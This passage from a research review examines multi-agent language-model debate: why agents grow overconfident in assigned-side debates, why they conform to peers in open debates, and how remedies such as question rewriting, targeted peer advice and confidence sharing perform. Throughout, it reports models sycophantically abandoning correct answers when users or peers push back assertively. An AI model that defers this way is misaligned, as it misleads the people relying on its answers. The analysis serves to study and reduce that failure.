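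| Adviser's stated accuracy | Initial confidence needed, by Bayes' rule | Initial confidence the model needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The most telling result is in the top row, where a model that had been 70% sure usually gave up its answer to an adviser that was right half the time, which is no better than a coin toss on a question with two options.

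When the model could see its own answer, it switched only 39.2% of the time. It still overweighted opposing advice, by a factor of about 2.0 after Kumaran and colleagues subtracted the boost from seeing the answer. The earlier example of an agent that is 80% sure and meets a dissenter with 70% accuracy shows roughly how these two errors combine. Under Bayes' rule, the agent's confidence should fall by 17 points, to 63%. With its answer hidden, its confidence would fall by about 43 points, to 37%, and it would switch. With its answer visible, its confidence would fall by 34 points but regain 21 from seeing the answer, ending at 67%. This is close to the ideal 63% because the two large errors nearly cancel out.

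The factors of 2.58 and 2.0 are only rough. When the adviser is right half the time, the Bayesian change is zero and the ratio is undefined. When the Bayesian change is tiny, a small deviation from it produces a huge ratio. The last two columns below show a simpler measure, the average gap in percentage points between the model's final confidence and the Bayesian figure.

| Model | Switched against opposing advice, answer hidden | Switched, answer shown | Confidence gap, hidden | Confidence gap, shown |
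|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | −30.0 | +8.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | −33.8 | +0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | −31.2 | −25.0 |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | – | – |

OpenAI doesn't release o1-preview's token scores, so only its choices are known. Its test also used just 150 questions per combination. A fifth model, from DeepSeek, did not follow advice at all.

GPT-4o differs from the other models. When it received no advice, seeing its own answer cut the rate at which it changed its mind from 35.2% to 0.7%, but when the advice opposed its answer, seeing that answer made little difference. Agents in a peer debate can see their own previous answers, so GPT-4o's sensitivity to opposition would probably outweigh its tendency to keep its answer.

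### Whether the model is attached to its own answer

A model might keep a visible answer just by copying it. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma which of two numbers was even, a task it never failed, and replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma then changed the answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the visible answer was its own and therefore right. So it did reconsider the question, although it kept the wrong answer about a quarter of the time.

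In another version, they described the visible answer as coming from a different language model. The model then changed the answer about as often when it was visible (33.2% of the time) as when it was hidden (31.3%). The bias therefore depends on the answer being labelled as the model's own.

*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) found much the same with moral dilemmas. Models stuck to a planted judgment far more often when the prompt presented it as their own earlier view than when it presented the same words as another AI's. The effect was large in the older models but much weaker in the newer ones. If that holds for factual questions, recent models may have less of the tendency that kept Gemma from giving in. The version Kumaran and colleagues published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026 still describes both biases as holding across diverse models.

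Kumaran and colleagues argue that sycophancy alone can't explain their results, because a sycophantic model should overweight agreement as much as dissent and should not cling to its own answer. The second reason is sound, but the first depends on a narrow definition of sycophancy, since an agreeable model has nothing to change when the adviser already agrees with it. They themselves suggest that training on human preferences may cause the oversensitivity to dissent. Agreeableness could therefore explain that bias, but not the model's tendency to cling to its own answer.

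### How two biases could produce both failures

In a peer debate, each agent sees its own answer and one or more opposing answers. If it gives too much weight to each opposing answer, a few of them can easily overcome its attachment to its own answer. This would explain why lone agents are so likely to switch and why an agent with a few supporters often holds firm.

In an assigned-side debate, the agent's own speeches accumulate. If each speech that the agent recognizes as its own adds to its confidence, its bets should rise from round to round, and they did.

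But the other bias, oversensitivity to disagreement, should lower the bets. A model that loses 30 points too much confidence when an adviser picks another latitude should lose a lot when an opponent attacks its case for two speeches. For one account to explain both failures, something must turn off that oversensitivity. The most plausible explanation, though only a guess, is that the model expects an assigned opponent to disagree and so doesn't treat the disagreement as a correction. Kumaran and colleagues' advisers gave no arguments, their model answered with a single letter, and they measured confidence that an answer was true, not confidence of winning. Nobody has shown that the confidence boost grows with the amount of text a model has written, or that it applies to a side the model did not choose.

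In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) show that the way an opposing argument is presented can change its effect. They took questions on which two models disagreed and gave one model the other's reasoning, either as a user's reply to its answer or in a side-by-side comparison where it picked the more accurate answer. Averaged over eight models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, the opposing answer won 56.1% of the time as a reply and 43.6% of the time side by side. Models whose own answer was correct abandoned it in about 45% of cases after a reply and 31% in the comparison. Only GPT-4o-mini gave way less in conversation.

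A model usually gave way more in the conversation, where the answer was presented as its own, even though attachment to that answer should have made it firmer. Peer debate also presents the other agents' answers as a new message after the agent's own, so part of the switching may come from the conversational format. But Kim and Khashabi's challenger was a user, and models may not defer to an opponent as they do to a user. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) reports that a user who keeps arguing for one side draws two to three times as much sycophantic agreement as direct questions do, even on matters of opinion. The committees that discussed survey questions among themselves barely changed their answers, which suggests that who is arguing matters as well as the topic.

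### When one agent's confidence feeds another's agreement

One failure could also lead to the other, even if they don't share a cause. An agent that is too sure of a wrong answer will probably argue for it forcefully, and a peer may take the forcefulness as a sign that the answer is right.

*When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025) tested how judges respond to confident falsehoods. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. One agent received the correct answer and explained it neutrally. Another was told to defend a false answer forcefully and emotionally, without admitting any doubt. Neither agent rebutted the other. A third copy of the same model read both statements in random order, chose one, and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The study used five open models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters.

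The persuasion override rate is the share of questions on which the judge picks the falsehood. To give more weight to confident mistakes, Agarwal and Khanna also computed

$$\text{CW-POR} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[\text{judge } i \text{ picks the falsehood}]\; c_i}{\sum_i c_i}$$

where $c_i$ is the judge's confidence on question $i$. They obtained it by multiplying the judge's rating, rescaled to a maximum of 1, by the probability the model assigned to its preferred answer. A rating of 4 out of 5 and a probability of 0.92 give 0.736.

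Suppose a judge has a confidence of 0.8 on two questions and 0.4 on two others, and gets one of the four wrong. The plain error rate is 25%. The weighted rate is 0.8/2.4, or 33%, if the mistake is one of the confident choices, and 17% if it is one of the hesitant ones. The measure therefore shows whether mistakes are more confident than other choices. Doubling every $c_i$ leaves it unchanged, so it doesn't show how confident the mistakes are, which is what Agarwal and Khanna intended it to show. A judge that is certain of every answer gets the same score as one that is equally unsure of every answer, if they make the same number of mistakes.

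All five models, acting as judges, sometimes chose the falsehood with high confidence. Most did best when the statements were limited to 90–120 words. They usually assigned lower probabilities to their wrong choices than to their right ones, but Phi-4, one of the largest, still assigned fairly high probabilities to its wrong choices.

This is weak evidence that confidence itself persuades. The falsehood was always stated forcefully and the truth neutrally, so the effects of confidence, emotion and content can't be separated. The judge was never tested alone, so some of its mistakes may be misconceptions it already held. It also started without an answer of its own, so the study doesn't test whether confidence makes a model abandon one.

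Kim and Khashabi's data allow a better comparison, though they did not design it for this purpose. Two of their challenges gave an answer without reasons, one tentatively ("Are you sure? I think the answer is C") and the other assertively ("The answer should be C").

| | Tentative challenge | Assertive challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct models that adopted the wrong answer | 42.5% | 75.7% |
| Wrong models that adopted the correct answer | 64.5% | 92.9% |

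Assertiveness raised the rates of both harmful and beneficial switches by about 30 points, with harmful switches rising slightly more. The models evidently gave weight to assertiveness without being any better able to tell when it was justified. Some may have read "should be" as an instruction, which would make the effect of confidence look larger than it is. Still, debates are likely to end in agreement sooner when overconfident agents write assertively, and the agreement will favor the most assertive agent.

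### The same models in both kinds of debate

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison of the two formats. It uses 620 difficult science and general-knowledge questions on which two models disagreed and one was right. In one condition, each model had to defend its first answer for five turns. In the other, the two models looked for the point that caused their disagreement, and each could keep its answer or adopt the other's. A much weaker model then judged the exchange.

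The judges were right 62.1% of the time after the cooperative discussions and 49.2% after the debates. The discussions ended in agreement on about 98% of questions, and the judges nearly always accepted the agreed answer, but that answer was often wrong. For GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the judges' accuracy averaged 56.5%, while always taking Claude's first answer would have given 64.4%. GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking did slightly better together (67.6%) than Kimi alone (64.9%).

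The published counts of each move make it possible to work out how readily the models gave way in each turn:

| Model | Correct answers abandoned | Wrong answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

GPT-4o switched answers almost every time, whether or not its original answer was right. Kumaran and colleagues found a close rate, 83.8%, when it saw opposing advice alongside its own answer, though the tasks were very different. Kimi gave up the fewest correct answers. It also kept about half of its wrong ones, but it still had the widest gap between how often it gave up wrong answers and how often it gave up correct ones.

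The models also rated their confidence as high, medium or low, and Jiang and colleagues converted these ratings to 75%, 50% and 25%. They report that the models were well calibrated when they ended a turn with the correct answer (a squared error of about 0.1) and badly calibrated when they ended with the wrong one (about 0.5). But a model that always answers "high" would get 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong. The scores therefore suggest that the models mostly reported high confidence whatever their answer, even when they had just adopted it.

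So a model can be overconfident and give way easily in the same discussion, because confidence here did not measure how firmly a model held its position. Since the two failures are not opposites, there is less need for a single cause to explain both. A habit of reporting high numbers would raise the bets of debaters that can't switch sides, and agents that can switch could still do so, but the habit alone would not make the bets keep rising.

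Jiang and colleagues report confidence ratings only for the cooperative discussions, so they can't say whether being assigned a side changes confidence. Their debaters also defended their own answers, whereas Prasad and Nguyen's defended a side they had not chosen. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) compares chosen with assigned sides, but it focuses on how persuasive the debaters are rather than how confident they are.

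Models differ so much that comparisons of debate formats have to use the same model throughout. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* ran 6,925 peer debates among copies of 14 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B revised their answers about equally often, but debate overturned 2.15% of Claude's correct majorities and 8.46% of Llama's. Across seven model families, those that changed their answers most readily when given prepared counter-arguments also tended to lose correct majorities most often (a rank correlation of 0.89). Low initial accuracy predicted these losses nearly as well, so some models may give way because they know less.

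### An experiment that would separate the explanations

No study found so far has had the same models rate the same quantity, on the same questions, in both kinds of debate. Such an experiment would need questions with an answer key. Its four conditions would combine whether debaters can change their answer with whether they are told to find the right answer or to win. In every condition, each debater would privately report, before and after reading the opponent's text, the chance that its current answer is correct and the chance that a judge will choose it. All conditions should use the same strong and weak rebuttals, prepared in advance, so that differences in the ratings between conditions can't come from differences in the arguments.

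| If the rise in confidence comes from | A strong rebuttal should have this effect |
|---|---|
| Rating the chance of winning | Ratings of correctness fall in all four conditions, while ratings of winning do not |
| Having a fixed side | Both ratings fall only when the debater may change its answer |
| The instruction to win | Both ratings fall only when the goal is the right answer |
| Attachment to its own text | Both ratings fall further when the prompt attributes the debater's earlier speeches to another agent |

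The last row requires another condition in which the prompt attributes the debater's own speeches to someone else, as Kumaran and colleagues did with a single answer. Assigning some debaters their own first answer and others the opposite one would show whether attachment to a side depends on having chosen it. Several causes may operate at once, but each would affect the two ratings differently.

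## What attempted remedies reveal about the causes

If a remedy removes a suspected cause and the failure shrinks, that is evidence for the cause. But most remedies for debate failures change several things at once, so the strength of the evidence depends heavily on what the researchers compared them with.

### Prompts against overconfidence

Prasad and Nguyen tried three changes to their debaters' instructions. In the first, they told each debater to think through why it would win and to consider explicitly why its opponent could win. In the second, they used a published prompting method that has the model reason from a different perspective. In the third, they told debaters that the opponent was highly skilled, although it was another copy of the same model.

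| Instruction | Average opening bet | Average closing bet | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate between copies | 64.1 | 75.2 | 11.1 |
| Consider why the opponent could win | 67.0 | 70.1 | 3.1 |
| Shift perspective | 71.0 | 76.7 | 5.7 |
| The opponent is highly skilled | 63.9 | 70.6 | 6.7 |

The first prompt cut the rise by almost three quarters. This supports the view that debaters neglect the evidence against them, since they could evidently find reasons for doubt when told to look. However, a prompt that mentions losing also hints that debaters should report a modest number. Testing an instruction to reflect for longer that doesn't mention the opponent would help separate the two explanations.

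An instruction can also reduce the rise in bets without making them accurate. Debaters told to consider their opponent's chances opened slightly higher than usual, and those told to shift perspective closed higher than debaters with no special instructions. By contrast, telling debaters that the odds were even lowered their opening bets to 50, but the bets still rose by seven points. This is further evidence that the level of the bets and their rise have different causes.

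Telling debaters that their opponent was skilled did not change their opening bets. Prasad and Nguyen suggest that making a model consider itself relatively weaker encourages caution, but a debater that believed the claim should then have been more cautious from the start. The claim made a difference only once debaters had their opponent's speeches to read. This fits the idea that debaters at first judge their own speech and hardly consider their opponent.

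None of the three prompts made the ratings accurate. Each side's final ratings still averaged 70 or more, when the average should be 50. An average of 50 would not be enough to show accuracy, because accurate debaters must also give lower ratings when they are losing. Debates between copies of the same model are a poor test of this because there is no answer key for who won.

### Rewriting the question

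Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2025), in *CONSENSAGENT*, set out to stop agents from copying one another. Their agents answer a question, explain their answers, state their confidence and debate. Meanwhile, a program watches for three signs of trouble:

- Most agents keep their answers from one round to the next without reaching agreement.
- Most agents swap answers with each other.
- Agents adopt a peer's answer with an explanation that closely resembles the peer's (a cosine similarity above 0.8).

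Any of these triggers a rewrite of the question by a specially trained copy of GPT-4o, and the agents continue with the new version.

To train the rewriter, Pitre and colleagues took 150 practice questions from each test. They gave GPT-4o each question, the agents' discussion of it and the correct answer. GPT-4o identified three problems with the wording and wrote three new versions, and the researchers kept the version on which several models did best. They then trained GPT-4o on the 100 most successful rewrites. During the actual test, the rewriter receives only the original question.

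CONSENSAGENT averaged 75.5% accuracy over six tests with one Llama 3, one Mistral and one GPT-4o agent. ReConcile, an earlier method in which different models discuss a question and cast votes weighted by their confidence, averaged 66.8%. Without its rewriting step, CONSENSAGENT scored 60.0%.

The rewriting lengthens the question from about 30 words to 100, removes irrelevant details and adds steps to follow, but does not ask agents to be less agreeable. Pitre and colleagues examined wrong answers and failures to agree, and traced half of them to agents misunderstanding the prompt, 40% to ambiguous instructions and the rest to formatting. The correct answer had come up in just over 20% of the debates that ended with a wrong one, so most of these groups had no correct answer to abandon. The remedy's success therefore fits shared misunderstandings as the cause better than sycophancy. Copying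 did fall by 7–30%, but Pitre and colleagues attribute part of that to shorter debates.

With the remedy, about 90% of debates reached consensus within three rounds, compared with fewer than 70% without it. Accuracy also rose, so speed alone is a poor sign that a consensus is premature.

CONSENSAGENT had an advantage in the comparison because its rewriter had learned from correct answers to similar questions and the other methods had not. A rewriter trained on more general data still beat the strongest alternative by about 7%. With three GPT agents, the full system averaged 68.5%, only two points more than a single GPT-4o that had seen five worked examples. Giving the rewritten question to a single agent would show how much the debate adds. Yao and colleagues object that the method treats sycophancy as purely harmful, when it can help an agent accept a peer's correct answer.

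### Hiding who said what

A standard debate prompt labels one answer as the agent's own and the others as its peers'. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) removed these labels. They ran debates among groups of five copies of one model, with each agent reading one peer's answer, and looked at cases where the two had disagreed. They define conformity as the share of these cases in which the agent switches to the peer's answer, and obstinacy as the share in which it repeats its own.

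With the labels in place, conformity usually exceeded obstinacy in the four models tested. For the largest, Qwen2.5 32B, removing the labels shrank this gap on MMLU from 0.608 to 0.024.

Choi and colleagues explain the gap by extending the counting theory from their earlier work on debate and voting. An agent starts with a count $\alpha$ for each answer, then adds a weight $w_{\text{own}}$ to the count for its own last answer and $w_{\text{peer}}$ to the count for its peer's. If the counts then add up to $A$,

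$$\text{conformity} - \text{obstinacy} = \frac{(\alpha_{\text{peer}} - \alpha_{\text{own}}) + (w_{\text{peer}} - w_{\text{own}})}{A}$$

The first difference reflects the agent's prior beliefs, and the second reflects the labels. Suppose an agent starts with a count of 3 for its own answer and 2 for its peer's, then adds a weight of 1 to its own and 4 to its peer's. The counts become 4 and 6, so it will conform 60% of the time, although it initially favored its own answer. If it split the same total weight equally, the counts would be 5.5 and 4.5, and it would conform 45% of the time.

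The near-zero gap without labels is almost guaranteed, because a copy of the model cannot favor its own answer if nothing marks it. The large gap with labels is more informative. Agents see the answers in both conditions, so the labels must affect how they choose. This is some of the better evidence that agents defer to peers, but it does not prove sycophancy, since the request for an update may itself suggest that the first answer was wrong.

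The direction of the effect also varies. On GSM8K, Mistral 7B kept its own answer more often than it switched to a peer's, and Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma tended to keep answers labelled as its own.

Hiding the labels need not make the group more accurate. In the counting theory, if the agent and its peer each have a chance $p$ of being right and the agent's counts add up to $S$, its expected new belief in the correct answer is

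$$\frac{Sp + w_{\text{own}}\,p + w_{\text{peer}}\,p}{S + w_{\text{own}} + w_{\text{peer}}} = p$$

The weights cancel out. A deferential agent and an impartial one therefore have the same expected accuracy, although they follow different answers.

The deference may also start before training on human preferences. Kumarappan and Mujoo, in *Not Just RLHF*, report that correct answers flipped to wrong ones at rates of 44–98% in the failures they studied. Base models from four families showed the same pattern before any preference training, which partly reduced it. They traced the effect to a group of middle layers that combine a message's framing with the strength of the consensus behind it. The base-model results count against the claim that rewards for agreement created the deference, though those rewards could still strengthen it in some models. The results also suggest that cleaner preference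 data would not remove the problem.

### Choosing which peers an agent reads

Another approach keeps the labels but controls who reads whom. In DEAR, a method from Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, a program compares the agents' conclusions and reasoning after each round. It gives each pair a similarity $e_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. For a group of $V$ agents, it then calculates

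$$b_{ij} = \frac{e_{ij}}{V + \sum_k e_{ik}}, \qquad u_i = \frac{V}{V + \sum_k e_{ik}}$$

Here $b_{ij}$ is agent $i$'s tendency to consult peer $j$, and $u_i$ is its uncertainty. If one of three agents has a similarity of 0.9 with one peer and 0.6 with the other, its tendencies to consult them are 0.20 and 0.13, and its uncertainty is 0.67.

Two small decision programs use these numbers. One selects which peers' responses each agent will read in the next round. The other adjusts how random each agent's next response will be. Wu and colleagues train both by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depends on whether the final answer is correct, and leave the language models unchanged. They report higher accuracy and lower token use than existing debate methods on four math tests and four question-answering tests.

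The similarities don't show which agents are right. The calculated uncertainty falls as agents agree, even if they agree because they share a misconception. The programs must use the rewards to learn when to trust agreement. They also receive each agent's identity, so in a mixed group they could simply learn to rely on the strongest model.

Any gain from DEAR could come from choosing the right peers, from reading fewer of them or from the adjusted randomness. Letting each agent read as many peers as it does under DEAR, but choosing them at random, would show how much the choice of peers matters.

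### Asking for criticism of a particular peer

In ordinary peer debate, every agent sees the others' answers but doesn't have to examine any particular one. Bao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Answer Sharing*, add this requirement in a method called TrueMAD. After each round, every agent writes advice to every other agent about that agent's reasoning. The advice can point out an error, support a sound step, refine an argument or ask a question. Each agent then revises its answer after reading the group's responses and the advice addressed to it.

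The main experiments ran four copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B for five rounds on GPQA, TruthfulQA and AIME, which consists of high-school math competition problems. Two control conditions used as many extra calls to the model as TrueMAD did. In one, agents wrote general notes on the group's answers, and in the other, they criticized their own answers. The table shows the agents' average accuracy after the last round.

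| Method | AIME | GPQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 29.8% | 54.1% | 77.9% |
| Debate with an instruction to evaluate peers | 30.4% | 55.3% | 78.0% |
| Extra general notes | 31.5% | 56.4% | 77.1% |
| Extra self-criticism | 33.3% | 54.6% | 75.2% |
| Advice to particular peers | 35.4% | 58.0% | 79.3% |

TrueMAD beat ordinary debate by 3.6 percentage points on average, and the group's majority answer improved by 3.5 points. TrueMAD beat general notes by 2.6 points, so the extra computation explains only part of the gain. A general instruction to evaluate peers' answers helped little. Bao and colleagues also found gains of about four points on AIME with GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B.

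Most of the benefit of targeted advice came on questions where at most one of the four agents was right at first. On those questions, final accuracy rose from 7.6% to 14.7% on AIME and from 9.8% to 17.2% on GPQA. Groups that started with at least three correct agents did about equally well with targeted advice and in ordinary debates. In ordinary debates on AIME, a correct agent was more likely to switch to a wrong answer in a given round than a wrong agent was to switch to the right one. With targeted advice, wrong agents were about twice as likely to switch to the right answer as correct agents were to switch to a wrong one.

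The result suggests that agents can recognize some errors but do not look closely enough in an ordinary debate. If agents simply deferred to their peers, a lone correct agent, which receives advice from three mistaken ones, should have done worse with more messages from them. The pooling view's pessimistic conclusion also need not hold, because correct answers can spread if close examination favors them.

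Targeted arguments can mislead as well. Using questions on which GPT-4o seemed easily swayed, Hao and colleagues presented models with a correct answer as their own earlier one, then showed them a wrong answer from one peer. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 64.4% of the time when the peer gave no reasons and 87.0% of the time when it gave a plausible argument specific to the question. The same arguments raised the rate from 20.0% to 37.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23.4% to 54.4% for Qwen3-Plus. Advice therefore helps only if correct agents argue better than mistaken ones, or if agents can tell the difference.

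The size of TrueMAD's advantage is uncertain. Each figure is an average of three runs, with standard deviations of up to 2.7 points. Every method also started from its own fresh set of answers, so Bao and colleagues call the comparison with the controls supporting evidence rather than proof.

### Making agents more independent

Hao and colleagues tested the most obvious remedy for conformity, an instruction encouraging agents to think independently. They first built a statistical model to predict which agents would adopt a peer's answer. It used nine features available before the agents saw each other's answers, such as the token probability of the agent's answer and the number of peers who shared it. They then used the instruction in the 1,040 cases (20%) with the highest predicted risk.

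| Change in the 1,040 cases | Percentage points | Approximate number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Correct agents adopting a wrong answer | −1.44 | 15 fewer |
| Wrong agents adopting the correct answer | −2.12 | 22 fewer |
| Wrong agents adopting another wrong answer | −5.48 | 57 fewer |
| Accuracy | −0.77 | 8 fewer correct |

The instruction made agents hold their positions more firmly, whether they were right or wrong. Its effect on accuracy could be anything from a loss of about 3.5 points to a gain of two, so the experiment gives no evidence that independence improved accuracy.

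The same instruction worked well when Hao and colleagues used the answer key to choose which agents received it. From the agents that had started with the correct answer and kept it when reconsidering alone, they picked the 20% most likely to give it up. Accuracy in this group rose from 42.5% to 57.1%. This is close to what one would expect, because an agent that starts out right can only lose by switching.

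Together, the two experiments show that conformity causes some errors and that a prompt can reduce it. They also show that reducing conformity is not enough, because the agents lack a way to tell good peer answers from bad ones. The features predicted fairly well which agents would adopt a peer's answer (an AUROC of 0.80) but much less well which would be harmed by doing so (0.66). Yao and colleagues' persona experiments are consistent with this, since making agents less agreeable recovered only part of the accuracy lost in debate.

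### Sharing confidence

Confidence might supply that missing signal, because an unsure agent could follow a sure one. Chen, Saha and Bansal built ReConcile around this idea in 2023. CONSENSAGENT also lets agents see one another's stated confidence and, if they still disagree at the end, scores each answer with

$$\text{score} = \bar c \,\log(1+n)\,(1+S)$$

where $\bar c$ is the average confidence of the agents that gave the answer, $n$ is their number, and $S$ rewards answers that agents have kept since early rounds. If $S$ is equal for both answers, one agent with 100% confidence loses to two agents with anything above 63%.

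Removing the confidence scores lowered CONSENSAGENT's average accuracy from 75.5% to 69.5%, with a drop on all six tests. The scores may be especially useful in a group like this one, where GPT-4o works with two much weaker models. But removing them changed both what the agents read and how the program chose the final answer, so the result does not show which change lowered accuracy.

Sharing confidence is risky because the right response to a stated confidence depends on how often peers who state it are right. Suppose an agent is 60% sure of its answer to a question with two options, and a peer with 90% confidence chooses the other. If peers that state 90% are right 90% of the time, the agent should now be only 14% sure of its answer and switch. If such peers are right just 55% of the time, the agent should still be 55% sure and keep its answer. An agent that trusts the 90% figure in the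 second case will give up the answer that is more likely to be right.

GPT-4o's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether its answers are correct. In Hao and colleagues' data, it averaged 99.5% for correct answers and 97.2% for wrong ones, although the model was wrong on a quarter of the questions. If three agents give the same wrong answer and two give the right one, weighting their votes by these averages produces totals of 292 for the wrong answer and 199 for the right one, so the wrong answer wins, as it would without weights. Token probability separated correct and wrong answers slightly better, averaging 91.7% and 87.1%, but the values overlapped heavily.

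In a mixed group, confidence can also favor the wrong model. Prasad and Nguyen found no link between a model's overconfidence and its size or benchmark scores. Against other models, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had an average opening confidence of 79.1, compared with 67.3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These figures measure confidence in winning a debate, but a similar pattern in ratings of correctness would give the smaller model more influence.

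More recent work is divided on how to use confidence. The method in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, described earlier, depends on confidence rising with correctness. Wu and colleagues argue that it often doesn't, so a filter that passes on only confident answers may spread confident mistakes and make conformity worse. They therefore built DEAR on similarities between agents instead.

### Mixing different models

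If the main problem is that copies of a model share mistakes, mixing models that make different mistakes should help. CONSENSAGENT's mixed group scored 75.5%, compared with 68.5% for its three GPT agents. Just over half of that difference came from one trivia test, on which the mixed group scored 77% and the GPT agents 55%.

The rewriting step seems to have been essential. Without it, the mixed group averaged 60.0%, about the same as a single GPT-4o answering without examples (60.2%). Mixing alone therefore gave no clear benefit over the group's best member. This agrees with Wynn and colleagues' finding that weaker agents can lower a mixed group's performance.

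Researchers can also vary how copies of one model approach a problem. In DMAD, one of the methods that Bao and colleagues tested, one agent answers directly, another reasons step by step, a third begins from general principles and a fourth revises its own draft. On average, this made agents only 0.8 points more accurate than in ordinary debate. When agents also gave each other targeted advice, the same variety raised accuracy by 1.9 points. The difference between these gains is small compared with the variation between runs, but it makes sense, because variety makes it more likely that at least one agent has the right answer, and the others still have to recognize it.

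### What the remedies cost

Taking a majority vote over independent answers is the way to combine them that needs the least computation, so a remedy should outperform it by enough to justify the extra computation. Hao and colleagues give the clearest comparison, for GPT-4o on 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 75.13% | 700 |
| Vote among five answers | 76.22% | 3,500 |
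| Vote after reconsidering alone | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Vote after seeing peers' bare answers | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| Vote after reading peers' reasoning | 77.35% | 7,019 |

The last three methods used fewer tokens because they ran a second round only on the one-fifth of questions where the agents had disagreed. Debate with full reasoning used about as many tokens as ten independent answers would have.

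CONSENSAGENT shortens the debate but requires training a rewriter first. TrueMAD takes much more computation to run. Based on the method's description, four agents debating for five rounds make 20 calls to the model, and the advice adds 12 calls before each of the four revisions, for a total of 68. Bao and colleagues do not report the result of a vote on the agents' first answers or on 68 independent answers. On AIME, where a single agent was right only 23% of the time, even a very large vote might keep returning the same popular mistake, so targeted advice could be worth the extra calls. On TruthfulQA, where a single agent already scored 77%, the advice raised accuracy by only 1.4 points over ordinary debate, and a vote could plausibly match that with far fewer calls.
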